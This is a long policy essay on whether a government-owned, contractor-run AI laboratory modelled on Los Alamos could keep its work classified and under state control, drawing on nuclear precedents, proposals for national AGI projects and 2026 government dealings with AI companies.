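Who the customer is gives a weaker guide to whether the work stays secret. USEC sold most of its fuel to electricity companies, many of them abroad, but the government still protected the technology because it could help another country make a bomb. The federal government pays for most of the research at Argonne and Brookhaven, yet it lets the scientists publish it.

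A government seems more likely to sell an operation that has customers besides itself. USEC had 64 electricity companies as customers when the government sold it, and QinetiQ's managers hoped to sell much more outside the ministry. Investors could expect a profit from both. A warhead laboratory has only one lawful customer, so selling it would mostly replace a contractor with a monopoly supplier. Private ownership is still possible, since BWXT makes naval reactor fuel for a single military buyer.

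State ownership of the site also makes it easier to take back control. Britain could dismiss AWE's contractors without buying a laboratory from them, and the United States got Paducah back when USEC stopped using it. But USEC's lease gave the Department of Energy no say over whether Paducah kept producing, so the department still lost the capability it needed.

#### What these cases cannot prove

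For the American nuclear cases, the finding that secrecy follows the subject is partly true by definition, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information secret based on its subject. A different law might have produced a different result. QinetiQ is a useful comparison because much of its sensitive work had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and the government protected that work too.

Governments also chose what to sell or lease. Britain kept DERA's most sensitive work and sold the rest, and the United States excluded highly enriched uranium from USEC's lease. They may have avoided the transfers that would have weakened secrecy. In none of these cases did a government sell a complete nuclear weapons laboratory, so this evidence doesn't show whether such a laboratory's secrets would have stayed safe.

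The cases are not independent either. Britain and the United States share nuclear secrets, American officials influenced how Britain divided DERA, and Lockheed Martin ran both Sandia and AWE for years. The two countries are close allies with strong courts and long-established secrecy laws, so we may learn little from them about other countries.

Finally, the government can decide to stop keeping a subject secret, as it did with much of civilian reactor technology in the 1950s. Someone who predicted in 1950, from the subject alone, that this technology would stay secret would have been wrong about much of it.

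## Has anyone proposed or begun a state AI laboratory on this model?

Several writers have proposed a national AI project. One plan is much like Los Alamos, with the Department of Energy supervising and private companies doing the work. The US government has not announced such a project, but by December 2026 it had gained considerable influence over private AI companies, including a say in which models they release and how they handle codebreaking research.

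An AI laboratory that fully matched the Los Alamos model would have a government-owned site, secret work and an outside operator. Many plans called a "Manhattan Project" or "nationalization" include only one or two of these features, or leave them unspecified.

### Plans for a secret national project

The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every task, might arrive before the end of the decade. As Harris and Harris recount in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), he argued that once the security agencies understood the stakes, proposals that had seemed outrageous would reach the president's desk, from locking down the AI companies to nationalizing their research. A company could keep its buildings under a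 lockdown but would lose them to the state under nationalization, which would still leave open who should run them.

Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every kind of thinking. It's unclear from the name who would own or operate the program, since the wartime project relied on both universities and companies.

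Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, tried to work out the details. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and builders of data centers. They concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and that faster American progress would therefore help China too. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, and they blacked out parts of the published text, so their claims about spying are hard to check.

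Harris and Harris want a new data center with security built in from the start, and a counterintelligence team that actively disrupts rival projects. They think that if a single department oversees the project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which knows how to run secure sites and supercomputers but has limited experience with the kind that AI companies use for training. Most of the energy and security specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving work day to day. The government would therefore supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command, while AI companies would supply the technical expertise.

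This is close to the bargain the Atomic Energy Commission made with its contractors. But the plan includes an option for the department to sponsor a group of FFRDCs to oversee the project. Contractors would then help supervise other contractors, and the Bell Report's warning would apply even more strongly.

The project would also be funded differently. Harris and Harris cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That is about 70 times what NNSA committed to Los Alamos that fiscal year, and they expect a secure project to cost significantly more. They doubt the government could pay for all of it. Private investors would pay to improve the AI and receive profits from any models the project could safely sell, while the government would pay for security and oversight. Unlike Triad, which earns only a fee, these investors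 would have a strong reason to press for the models' release.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) starts from a scenario in which the United States has already taken direct control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should. Her main concern is that the people in charge might learn of a danger too late or be unable to stop the work.

She therefore wants a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model's training grew by a set amount, and whenever it showed a capability listed as dangerous. For emergencies, she points to a federal alert system set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine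 and a half hours to less than one hour.

This board would decide before each big step, which is closer to how Naval Reactors works. NNSA mostly grades Triad after the work is done. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff to have a formal process for disputing safety decisions, with a representative to protect their identity. The Department of Energy canceled an order with a similar purpose in August 2026, so copying the national laboratories' current rules would not provide such a process.

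The project Hastings-Woodhouse describes might not require the government to buy anything. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the President require companies to accept national defense contracts and direct scarce supplies to that work. If the project took most of the advanced computing power, nobody else could train a leading model. She notes that people dispute whether the law could support this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

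### Public laboratories instead of secret ones

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the government take over the two companies if investors decide they cannot make enough money, and make their models open and transparent. The result would be almost the opposite of a classified site. So far, investors have not reached that conclusion.

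Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, and Congress would oversee it. Local or regional bodies would own the data centers and run them like water or electricity utilities. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

They specify public ownership and openness, but their comparison with the national laboratories is loose. They want government agencies whose staff earn civil service pay, and say employees who object can leave. Most national laboratories use contractors partly to avoid civil service pay. A public AI agency could struggle to keep its best researchers if private companies were still hiring.

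In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman also called for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, but he compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction, and governments usually keep such weapons secret. We therefore can't tell from someone's support for nationalization how much the public would be allowed to see.

### The case against a takeover

Some analysts expect the government to get most of what it wants without owning anything, a process they call soft nationalization. It could demand reports on new models, vet customers, or place permanent inspectors inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at the privatized enrichment plants. Officials could add such measures one at a time as their worries grew.

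*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review, predicts that government control will come in stages. The US government would first learn what the companies are building, then attach conditions to some training and releases, and later bring selected work into secure facilities. It would seriously consider a full takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. A takeover would raise hard questions about compensation and constitutional rights, and the companies are closely tied to cloud providers, power suppliers and millions of customers. The article predicts that China will also steer its companies rather than seize them, because seizing one could drive away the researchers who make it valuable.

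This is mainly a forecast, and it allows for a takeover after a large enough shock. As a plan for secrecy, it has the weakness that spreading work over several companies gives spies more places to look.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to national ownership itself. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), he proposes that one or more private companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies. They could also put data centers in several countries, as far as security allowed, to make seizure harder.

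Bostrom's main argument is about fairness. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's people, and an American state project would exclude everyone else from ownership. He compares such a project with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. An American project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake.

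The gap is fairly small, and the calculation assumes that foreigners get nothing from a state project, although anyone can use the research that Argonne and Brookhaven publish. Bostrom argues more convincingly that rivals would have less reason to race against or sabotage a project if they owned shares in it. But he accepts that a host government might restrict foreign sales anyway, and that China would probably keep its own program.

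Bostrom's plan would make state ownership as difficult as possible, but the government could still vet staff, demand protection against spying, and stop development until a company met its safety standards.

Adam Thierer opposes state control more broadly in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. He argues that competing companies discover which ideas work, while officials would choose winners for political reasons. He uses "soft" nationalization to mean government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals, rather than inspections and conditions. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every business.

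His argument is strong against a project that absorbs the whole industry, but weaker against a single secret laboratory that works alongside private companies, as the weapons laboratories do. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misdirecting AI policy.

The four plans with the most detail differ on all three points.

| Plan | Owner | Secrecy | Who runs the work |
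|---|---|---|---|
| Secure superintelligence project | Federal government, with profits for private investors | Very strict, with active counterintelligence | AI companies under federal supervision |
| Centralized project with a safety board | Federal control, perhaps without buying the companies | Plans for handling stolen models | Officials and a board of experts |
| Public AI laboratories | The public | Open | Government agencies |
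| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Protection against spying if the government demands it | Private companies |

### Who decides which models come out

The government's most visible dispute with an AI company was over how the government could use the company's models. In early 2026 Anthropic was already supplying its Claude models for classified government work, but it ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to the essay in The Cairo Review, the Pentagon resisted those limits. The operator of Los Alamos could not impose similar limits on warheads, because the government owns them and decides how they are used.

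In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order inviting companies to give it 30 days of access to each advanced model before release, with secret tests and a promise of confidentiality. Participation was voluntary, and the order rejected a licensing system. Around the same time, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed users could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions, and there was no settled procedure for deciding who was right.

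The government's role seems to have grown since then. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking agency, which is separate from NNSA, was examining models more thoroughly than the public knew. He compared this to a secret system of regulation, but did not name his sources or the models, so it is hard to tell whether companies could have refused.

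In October President Trump chose Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI*, 2026). The group's announced task was to consult widely, including with consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, rather than to run a laboratory.

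If VandeHei is right, officials can stop a product from reaching the public. This is real power over the companies' operations, but it comes at the end of the process. The companies still choose their research, hire their staff and own their computers.

### Government shares in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. The R Street Institute article also cites reports that senior administration officials held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. The administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which looks more like preparation for an emergency than a plan to start a laboratory.

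A government shareholding would be nearly the reverse of the arrangement at Los Alamos. If the government held half of an AI company's shares, it would own part of the operator, while the company would still own the data centers. The government might gain board seats and a share of the profits, but it could not turn the data centers over to a rival firm if the company performed badly. Shares alone would also not make any of the company's research secret.

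### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy's largest AI program, the Genesis Mission, uses laboratories that the government already owns. *Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2024), a page the department has since updated, describes the program as a single system that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI to speed up research.

The Genesis Mission was spread across 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's October 2026 announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reported that Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of them, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, and put the size of the whole mission at $5 billion.

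That is a large sum for scientific research, but less than 2 percent of what Harris and Harris expected the cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone. These projects apply AI to other problems and do not attempt to build the most capable general model in secret, although the department's October announcement uses the phrase "Super Intelligence for science". Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has spoken of an "Internet of Science" and denied taking money from other research to pay for it (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

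Through Genesis, the government already has some of what a classified AI laboratory would need: secure sites, experienced operators and staff who use AI for science. If it wanted to start secret AI development quickly, Los Alamos or Sandia would be an obvious place, though neither has the leading companies' researchers.

### The cryptography findings

The government has come closest to treating AI research as a state secret in cryptography, which protects messages, bank payments and much else. According to VandeHei, from the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

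The NSA announced on 2 December that one or more important methods of encryption were weaker than experts had believed. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and consulted the government closely on what to disclose. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

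Accounts differ on whether all the research stopped. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused it at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026, reprinted by Geo News). VandeHei thought it was unclear whether every company had agreed. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and it repeats the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

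Draft rules that the NSA has shared with AI companies would require government security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work. The agency might also see any important code-breaking result first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

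Nuclear weapons data are secret from the start, whereas the AI companies made their discoveries first and then agreed with officials on how to handle them. If such agreements became compulsory, the government would control who could do certain research in a private company's building, as it already does with defense contractors.

Clearances could cause serious trouble for companies with many foreign researchers, which would have to seek exemptions or give the work to American staff. One person told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, called the plan a nationalization of encryption research and predicted that it would fail because foreign companies could make the same discoveries. He may well be right that the secrets would not last, but the government could still impose secrecy on American companies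 in the meantime. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to make such decisions.

### Does a classified AI laboratory already exist?

No publicly known body qualifies as a state AI laboratory of this kind. Los Alamos and Sandia have the right owner, operators and secrecy, but their job is to maintain nuclear weapons, and their known Genesis projects use AI as a tool for other research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop advanced AI and now closely guard some of their findings, but they own their laboratories and sell most of their work to the public. Running a company's model on a secret government network doesn't create such a laboratory, because the company developed the model elsewhere.

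The NSA is harder to rule out. It has secret facilities and, in VandeHei's judgment, is the only federal agency with the expertise to test the most advanced models for dangers. Reports in June 2026 said it was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If the NSA had an equally capable model of its own, it would have less need for Anthropic's, though it might use both.

In 2025 Bostrom knew of no national government running a leading AGI project, but he added that he could speak only of what was public. A government project can be kept secret even from senior officials. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president after Franklin Roosevelt's death.

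## Would a classified AI laboratory follow the same pattern?

If the United States built a secret AI laboratory on the Los Alamos model and replaced its operator ten years later, the government would probably still own the site and set its rules. But keeping the work secret would be much harder than it is for nuclear weapons. An act of Congress protects nuclear weapons data, and a bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which private buyers cannot get. No such law covers AI research, and private companies lead the field.

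### What the government can make secret

No statute makes AI research secret because of its subject, but the Atomic Energy Act can apply to some model outputs. According to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well disclose Restricted Data, even if it assembles the answer from public sources. The Act does not cover the methods used to build the model.

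To classify those methods, officials would have to use the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs most other secrets. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, issued new appeal procedures under it (ISOO 2026).

The order sets four conditions for classifying information. The official must have the authority to classify, and must be able to identify or describe the damage that a release could cause. The information must fall into one of eight categories, and it must be owned by, controlled by, or produced by or for the government.

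AI research would easily fit the order's categories, which include cryptology, weaknesses in important systems, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. But the order's last condition prevents officials from classifying a training method that a private company invents with its own money, however dangerous they think it is.

Moving AI research into a government laboratory would let officials classify its results. Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a way to train a powerful model with a tenth of the usual computing power. The company can publish the method, sell it or keep it to itself. If the researcher instead worked for the operator of a government site, the operator would have produced the method for the government, and an official could classify it the same day. Contractor staff who think they have found something that needs classifying must protect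 it at once, and the responsible agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

The contract matters more than the building, so a company doing secret government work in its own offices would be in the same position. But a separate site makes disputes less likely, because it is easier to tell what the staff produced for the government from what they already knew when they arrived.

The position of companies that show the government their unreleased models is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that companies in the voluntary review may face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. Officials could presumably classify their own test results. It would be hard to argue that a company's own copy of the same information is now under government control, though the order does not define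 control.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic science that has no clear relation to national security, and from using secrecy to restrain competition. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs protection, they should leave it unclassified. But the order gives nobody a right to enforce these limits in court, and a President can rewrite them.

### How far secrecy can reach into private research

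The government has tried before to stop private citizens from publishing technical information. In 1979 it learned that *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, was about to explain how the hydrogen bomb worked. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing the article. In September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine then ran the article.

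No higher court decided whether the government could make Morland's own deductions secret. The ban lasted about six months. It covered a subject as dangerous as any, and the government could cite the country's strictest secrecy law. Officials trying to stop an article about AI would have no comparable law.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can apply to work that the government neither owns nor paid for. If a defense agency thinks disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep it secret and withhold the patent. In peacetime the order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. In 1978 the government placed such an order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and withdrew it within months, after academics protested.

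The Act would cover few of the most important AI methods, because it works mainly through patent applications. A company can instead keep its training methods and its models' weights (the numbers set during training) as trade secrets.

Congress could pass a new law to classify private AI research, but the law would face a serious constitutional problem. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying private research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher also think that federal agencies would need new legislation to claim this power.

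They think a law against releasing certain weights might survive where a law against publishing research would fail, because the First Amendment protects communication between people and weights are mostly instructions to a computer. The nearest precedent comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption program. A trial court agreed that software could be speech. The appeal judges did not extend that ruling to the form of code that only machines read, and the case never reached the Supreme Court.

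For now, the government depends heavily on cooperation. Google nearly halted its AI research on codebreaking in November 2026, and Anthropic had been holding back since October, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Reuters notes that the government often requires clearances for secret contract work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The government's last big attempt to control encryption, in the 1990s, failed.

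Voluntary secrecy can still be an early stage of more lasting secrecy. Leo Szilard and other physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, before the government required it. As Mark and Scher recount, one of those papers reported that carbon would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, turned to heavy water, and never got enough of it. In 1946 Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law.

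The law helps the government keep control of work done for it, whichever operator does the work. It gives the government little control over the same research at private companies, where most of it is now done.

### Who would own the models and the machines

A contract like Triad's would give the government the chips that the operator bought for the site, and probably the weights of any model trained there. But the operator of an AI laboratory would probably also bring its own models and software, which it would still own unless the contract transferred them. Ownership of a new model trained from one of the operator's would be legally unclear. If the government didn't settle that question before the operator left, it could own the laboratory but have no clear right to use its most valuable product.

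Equipment would also become outdated faster than at Los Alamos. A plutonium building is useful for decades and extremely hard to replace, whereas AI chips fall behind within a few years, so the government would have to keep buying new ones to stay near the frontier. If a tight budget prevented that, the government would still own the secure site, but the computers there might soon be obsolete.

Taking over an AI company would cost far more than any government laboratory does. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November. That is more than 400 times what NNSA committed to Los Alamos in fiscal year 2025.

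The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property, which usually means the market price. For Anthropic, a few weeks' difference in the valuation date could change that price by $700 billion. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the price investors paid in the offering, and about $2.2 trillion by 4 December at the share price Fortune reported.

A buyer of the whole company would also take on its debts and commitments. According to Fortune, Anthropic's filing before the share sale listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The government could try to avoid these commitments by taking only the weights, but it would then lack the computers to run them, because cloud companies own many of the data centers that AI companies use. These suppliers also have influence. The Cairo Review cites reports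 that Amazon's cloud business raised the alarm that led officials to restrict Fable 5.

Investors value Anthropic for the sales they expect it to make to the public. A classified laboratory would make few such sales, so taxpayers would spend much of the purchase price on a business that the government then mostly closed.

A President would also need help from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even though he said a strike would endanger troops in Korea. Congress would have to approve the money in any case.

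Ownership therefore makes lasting state control more likely at a new government site, as long as Congress keeps paying for equipment and the contract specifies who owns the models. It is a weaker reason to expect control through a takeover, because the price makes a takeover unlikely.

### Customers, rivals and staff

More than a billion people use AI, mostly through private companies, whereas a weapons laboratory has one customer. A government that cut off public access to a leading company's models would have to justify the decision to the voters and businesses that relied on them. Many of those users would switch to other models. The Cairo Review argues that each increase in Washington's power over releases makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive because users see them as safer from sudden government decisions.

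Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the best are only some months behind the leading private models. If that gap stays the same, an ordinary advance at a classified laboratory would stay exclusive for perhaps a year. Officials could keep the documents secret for ten years, but for most of that time outsiders would already be able to do what they describe.

The encryption weaknesses are a good example, since two companies found them separately. Szilard's silence about carbon worked because German physicists made a mistake, and a government cannot count on its rivals to make similar mistakes.

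Staff would have more choice too. Someone who wants to design American nuclear warheads has to work at one of a few government laboratories, which is one reason most scientists stayed when Los Alamos and Livermore changed operators. An AI researcher could leave for a private company. They would still have to keep the laboratory's secrets, but would take with them the judgment and skill used to produce them. The Cairo Review describes losing the best researchers as a risk of a Chinese takeover. An American laboratory would face the same risk, especially during a change of operator, when staff are changing employers anyway and rivals know whom to recruit.

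All of this would matter less if companies stopped selling their most capable models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected companies and organizations because it worried about the model's hacking ability. VandeHei reported that officials have held back other models. A model too dangerous to sell has few approved users, and the government is prominent among them. Its developer would look more like a weapons contractor, and the public would have less to lose if the government took over the work.

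For this to support lasting control, someone would have to replace the income from sales, since current and expected sales pay for the research. Companies and foreign developers would also have to keep similar models off the market for years. The Mythos case gives little reason to expect that, because Anthropic later released Fable 5, a version of the same kind of model with added safeguards, to the public.

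The market therefore now makes lasting secrecy harder. It would start to make secrecy easier if the strongest models stayed unsold for a long time in every country that could build them.

### Three laboratories after ten years

The effect of a new operator would depend on how the laboratory began. Suppose the government started one of the three projects below in 2027 and looked for a new operator in 2037.

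| Starting point | Who owns the models | Who owns the chips and buildings | What officials could classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new government site | The government, except for models the operator brought with it | The government | Sensitive work done at the site |
| A company taken over whole | The government | The government owns some, and cloud companies own the rest | The company's unreleased work |
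| A temporary emergency project | The companies keep their earlier models, and contracts settle the rest | Mostly the companies | Work done for the project |

#### A new government site

This arrangement is the closest to Los Alamos. In 2037 the new operator would take over the buildings, chips, files and most of the staff. Like Triad, it could not declassify anything. The old operator would leave without the government's model weights.

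A classified AI laboratory would differ from Los Alamos in two important ways. First, an AI company might run the site using its own software, and if it were replaced, it could demand that software back or charge its successor for it. The government faced something similar with its naval reactors, where Bechtel lost the laboratories but kept the business that made the components. The government could avoid this problem by buying full rights to the software at the start, or by choosing an operator with no AI products to sell. Such an operator would also have fewer conflicts of interest, but choosing one would exclude the companies that know most about the work.

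The other difference is that nuclear weapons data stay secret until someone acts to release them, whereas the AI laboratory's documents would normally have a release date. Under the Obama administration's order, an official who cannot choose an earlier date normally marks information for release after ten years. Documents from the laboratory's first year would therefore reach their release date in 2037, just as the new operator arrived, unless officials chose to extend the secrecy to as much as 25 years.

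Daily direction would probably change the most. The Department of Energy has decades of orders on handling plutonium, but it would have to write most of its rules for advanced AI from scratch, relying on the first operator's experts. By 2037 those rules might suit the first operator's methods well. A new operator with different methods would ask to change the rules, and officials who had learned the subject from the first operator would have to judge whether the changes were safe.

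#### A company taken over whole

If the government bought an AI company, it would own the company's unreleased models and research, and officials could classify them. They could not recall papers the company had already published or erase what a billion people knew about how its products worked. Former employees would also retain much of what they had learned before the takeover.

The government would soon have to separate the secret work from the products it still wanted to sell, much as Britain divided its defense research agency. It would lose the income from those products if it discontinued them, but keeping them would mean running one of the world's largest software businesses.

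In 2037 the government might be running the laboratory without an outside operator, in which case it could appoint new managers, as Britain can at its nuclear weapons company. If it had hired an operator, it could replace that operator and keep the models, but the new operator would have to serve commercial customers as well as protect secrets.

The government might also sell the laboratory. This would be a much larger change than replacing the operator, because the government would no longer own the laboratory and could direct its daily work only as far as the sale contract and regulations allowed. Information classified before the sale would stay secret until officials released it, and the buyers would probably face limits on foreign ownership, as the investors who bought the uranium business did. The new owners could not freely sell or discuss the laboratory's classified research, which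 would lower the price.

#### A temporary emergency project

Suppose that instead of buying a company, the government ordered several to lend their best researchers and some of their computers to a guarded site for two years. The Defense Production Act might provide some of the authority. The companies would keep their property, but the government would owe them for using it. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the owner of a laundry the Army had taken over during the war was entitled to compensation for lost customers as well as rent. The government could owe an AI company a very large sum for two years of lost customers.

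If the project ended on time, there would be no operator to change in 2037, but the researchers would still be bound by secrecy. Someone who had learned a better training method at the guarded site could not use it in work elsewhere until an official declassified it, and might be unable to say which later ideas depended on it. The company and the government could argue for years over who had produced what. Officials could therefore have a reason to inspect private research long after the project had ended and the government had returned every chip.

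The project might also run past its planned end, as the University of California's wartime contract for Los Alamos did. As the borrowed chips aged, the government would buy replacements, and after several extensions it would own most of the site without having decided to. A competition for a new operator in 2037 would be a sign that the emergency project had become a permanent laboratory.

### Would the secrets outlast their usefulness?

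The spread of AI knowledge is the best reason to doubt that a classified laboratory would last. If rivals can match its work within a year, keeping that work secret seems pointless, and the government might give up the laboratory.

Governments often keep secrets that their rivals already know. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and several other countries have built hydrogen bombs since, but the United States still keeps its weapon designs secret. It has good reasons to, since a design could help yet another country, and officials risk more by releasing a secret than by keeping it. If an AI laboratory's knowledge spread, its secrecy would become less effective but would not necessarily end. Its staff could be forbidden for years to discuss methods that foreign students were learning from a textbook.

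People who expect control to last can also argue, with good reason, that Congress could solve the legal problems by passing an Atomic Energy Act for AI. It might do so quickly after a disaster, since it passed the 1946 Act less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Such a law would do more than anything else to make an AI laboratory resemble Los Alamos, because a later President could not repeal it alone.

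Congress had an easier job in 1946, though. Most of the people who knew how to build a bomb had worked on the government's own project, and the government already owned the plants. An AI law would apply to research that thousands of people do in private companies and universities, much of it hard to tell apart from ordinary software engineering, and it would not reach developers in China. Congress could more realistically protect a few narrow subjects, such as codebreaking methods or the weights of models that exceed a defined danger level. A narrow law could last a long time, but it would leave most AI research outside the government's control.

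### Making control reversible

A government that might want to give up control later would have to plan for it before the laboratory opened. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning from the start for what happens once a national project has built AGI. She also wants formal checkpoints where staff must show that continuing is safe, so that leaders can abandon the project if the evidence suggests otherwise. These measures would help stop dangerous work, but they would not determine who gets the laboratory afterward.

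#### Expiry dates

The simplest safeguard is a law that ends the project on a fixed date unless Congress votes to continue it, but expiry dates have a poor record when renewal is easy. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act dozens of times since 1950. Secrecy orders on inventions expire after a year in peacetime, but the government keeps thousands in force by renewing them.

An expiry date would work better if the people running the project could not extend it and if the project's funding ended on the same day. Congress could also require a larger majority for each renewal, though a later Congress could remove that rule. The law would have to specify what happens to the chips, model weights and staff, because legislators who expect chaos if the project expires will vote to renew it.

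#### Automatic declassification

Under the Obama administration's order, classified records with permanent historical value are already supposed to become public automatically after 25 years. Agencies can exempt records that would reveal current codebreaking methods, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or weaken advanced technology in a weapon system. Most exempt records must be released after 50 years, but agencies can ask to keep some secret for 75 years or longer. An AI laboratory's most important papers could easily qualify for one of those exemptions.

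Even 10 years is a long time in AI. The order also lets officials tie the end of secrecy to an event instead of a date, which would work better. For example, they could declassify a training method once a public model had matched its results. Someone outside the laboratory would have to judge whether that had happened, because the laboratory could always find some remaining difference.

The weights need different treatment. A model that can help design a biological weapon may be just as dangerous after 25 years, and nobody can take it back once it is public. An automatic deadline is much safer for records of spending, accidents and decisions, which are also the records the public would need most to judge whether the laboratory should continue.

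#### Outside review

The existing system of review is slow. The panel of senior officials that hears final appeals over what should stay secret had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The panel's rulings bind every agency, and only the President can overturn them. ISOO has told the panel's staff to look for decisions that could settle many cases at once, which may help reduce the backlog.

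Advisory boards have even less power. In September 2026 the government released secret records about the attacks of 11 September 2001, after an official board had lobbied for almost two decades (Public Interest Declassification Board, *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public*, 2026). Any of those records that dated from 2001 would have reached the general 25-year deadline at the end of December unless an agency had won an exemption, so the lobbying may have brought their release forward by less than four months.

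Part of the delay comes from agencies referring records to one another. The National Archives cannot release another agency's secrets on its own, and each agency with an interest in a document may insist on reviewing it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* blames this for delays of decades, and proposes that agencies spend a tenth of their secrecy budgets on declassification. An AI laboratory would probably involve the Department of Energy, the Pentagon and the NSA, so it would have the same problem from the start. Congress could avoid much of it by giving one body the power to make final declassification decisions.

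Reviewers could face more classified documents than they ever have. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 new decisions to classify information and 49 million cases in which staff copied or reused information that was already classified. AI agents working around the clock could produce classified reports far faster than people could read them. Reviewers would need AI tools too, preferably ones the laboratory had not built.

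A review board for an AI laboratory would need legal power from Congress, its own technical staff and access to the site. Without its own experts, it would have to rely on the laboratory's judgment of what was dangerous.

#### Rights to buy back assets

A government that took over a company or borrowed its equipment could promise the former owners a right to buy everything back. The contract would need a formula for the price, since the two sides would otherwise disagree badly about it later. A buyback right would work reasonably well for land, power connections and buildings, but the chips would be nearly worthless after ten years.

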